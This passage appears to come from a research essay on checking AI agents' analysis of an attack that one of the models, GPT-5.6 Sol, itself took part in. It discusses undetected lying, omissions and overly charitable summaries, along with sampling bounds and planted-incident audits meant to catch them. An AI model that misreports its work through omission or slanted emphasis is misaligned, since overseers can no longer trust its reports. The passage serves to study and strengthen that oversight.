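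GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI.

A natural response is that people can check a random sample of the work. This does set a limit on some errors, just as a sample of prompts limits how common an unseen pattern can be. If a reviewer checks $n$ random claims, would recognise a wrong one with probability $d$, and finds none, the 95% upper limit on the error rate $p$ is roughly

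$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

With 100 claims and a perfect reviewer, the limit is 3%. If the reviewer recognises only half the errors, the limit rises to 6%. A reviewer could realistically miss that many here, because the investigators found messages and fragments of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context.

Sampling works best for narrow questions about the whole collection. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. METR could do this check in six days, without anyone needing to understand the whole attack.

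Sampling is much less effective at catching omissions. A reviewer who checks only the claims in a report will never see what the agent left out, and a random sample of the original material will usually miss anything rare. If ten of the 70,000 messages were crucial, a sample of 100 would have about a 1.4% chance of including at least one. Errors of emphasis are even harder to catch, because every sentence in an overly charitable summary may be accurate.

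Investigators could borrow from the auditing games to measure omissions, by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the agents report. If the agents found all 20 hidden incidents, their miss rate for similar incidents would probably be below 14%. The hidden incidents would have to resemble real ones, though, and Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that planted behaviour can be much easier to spot.
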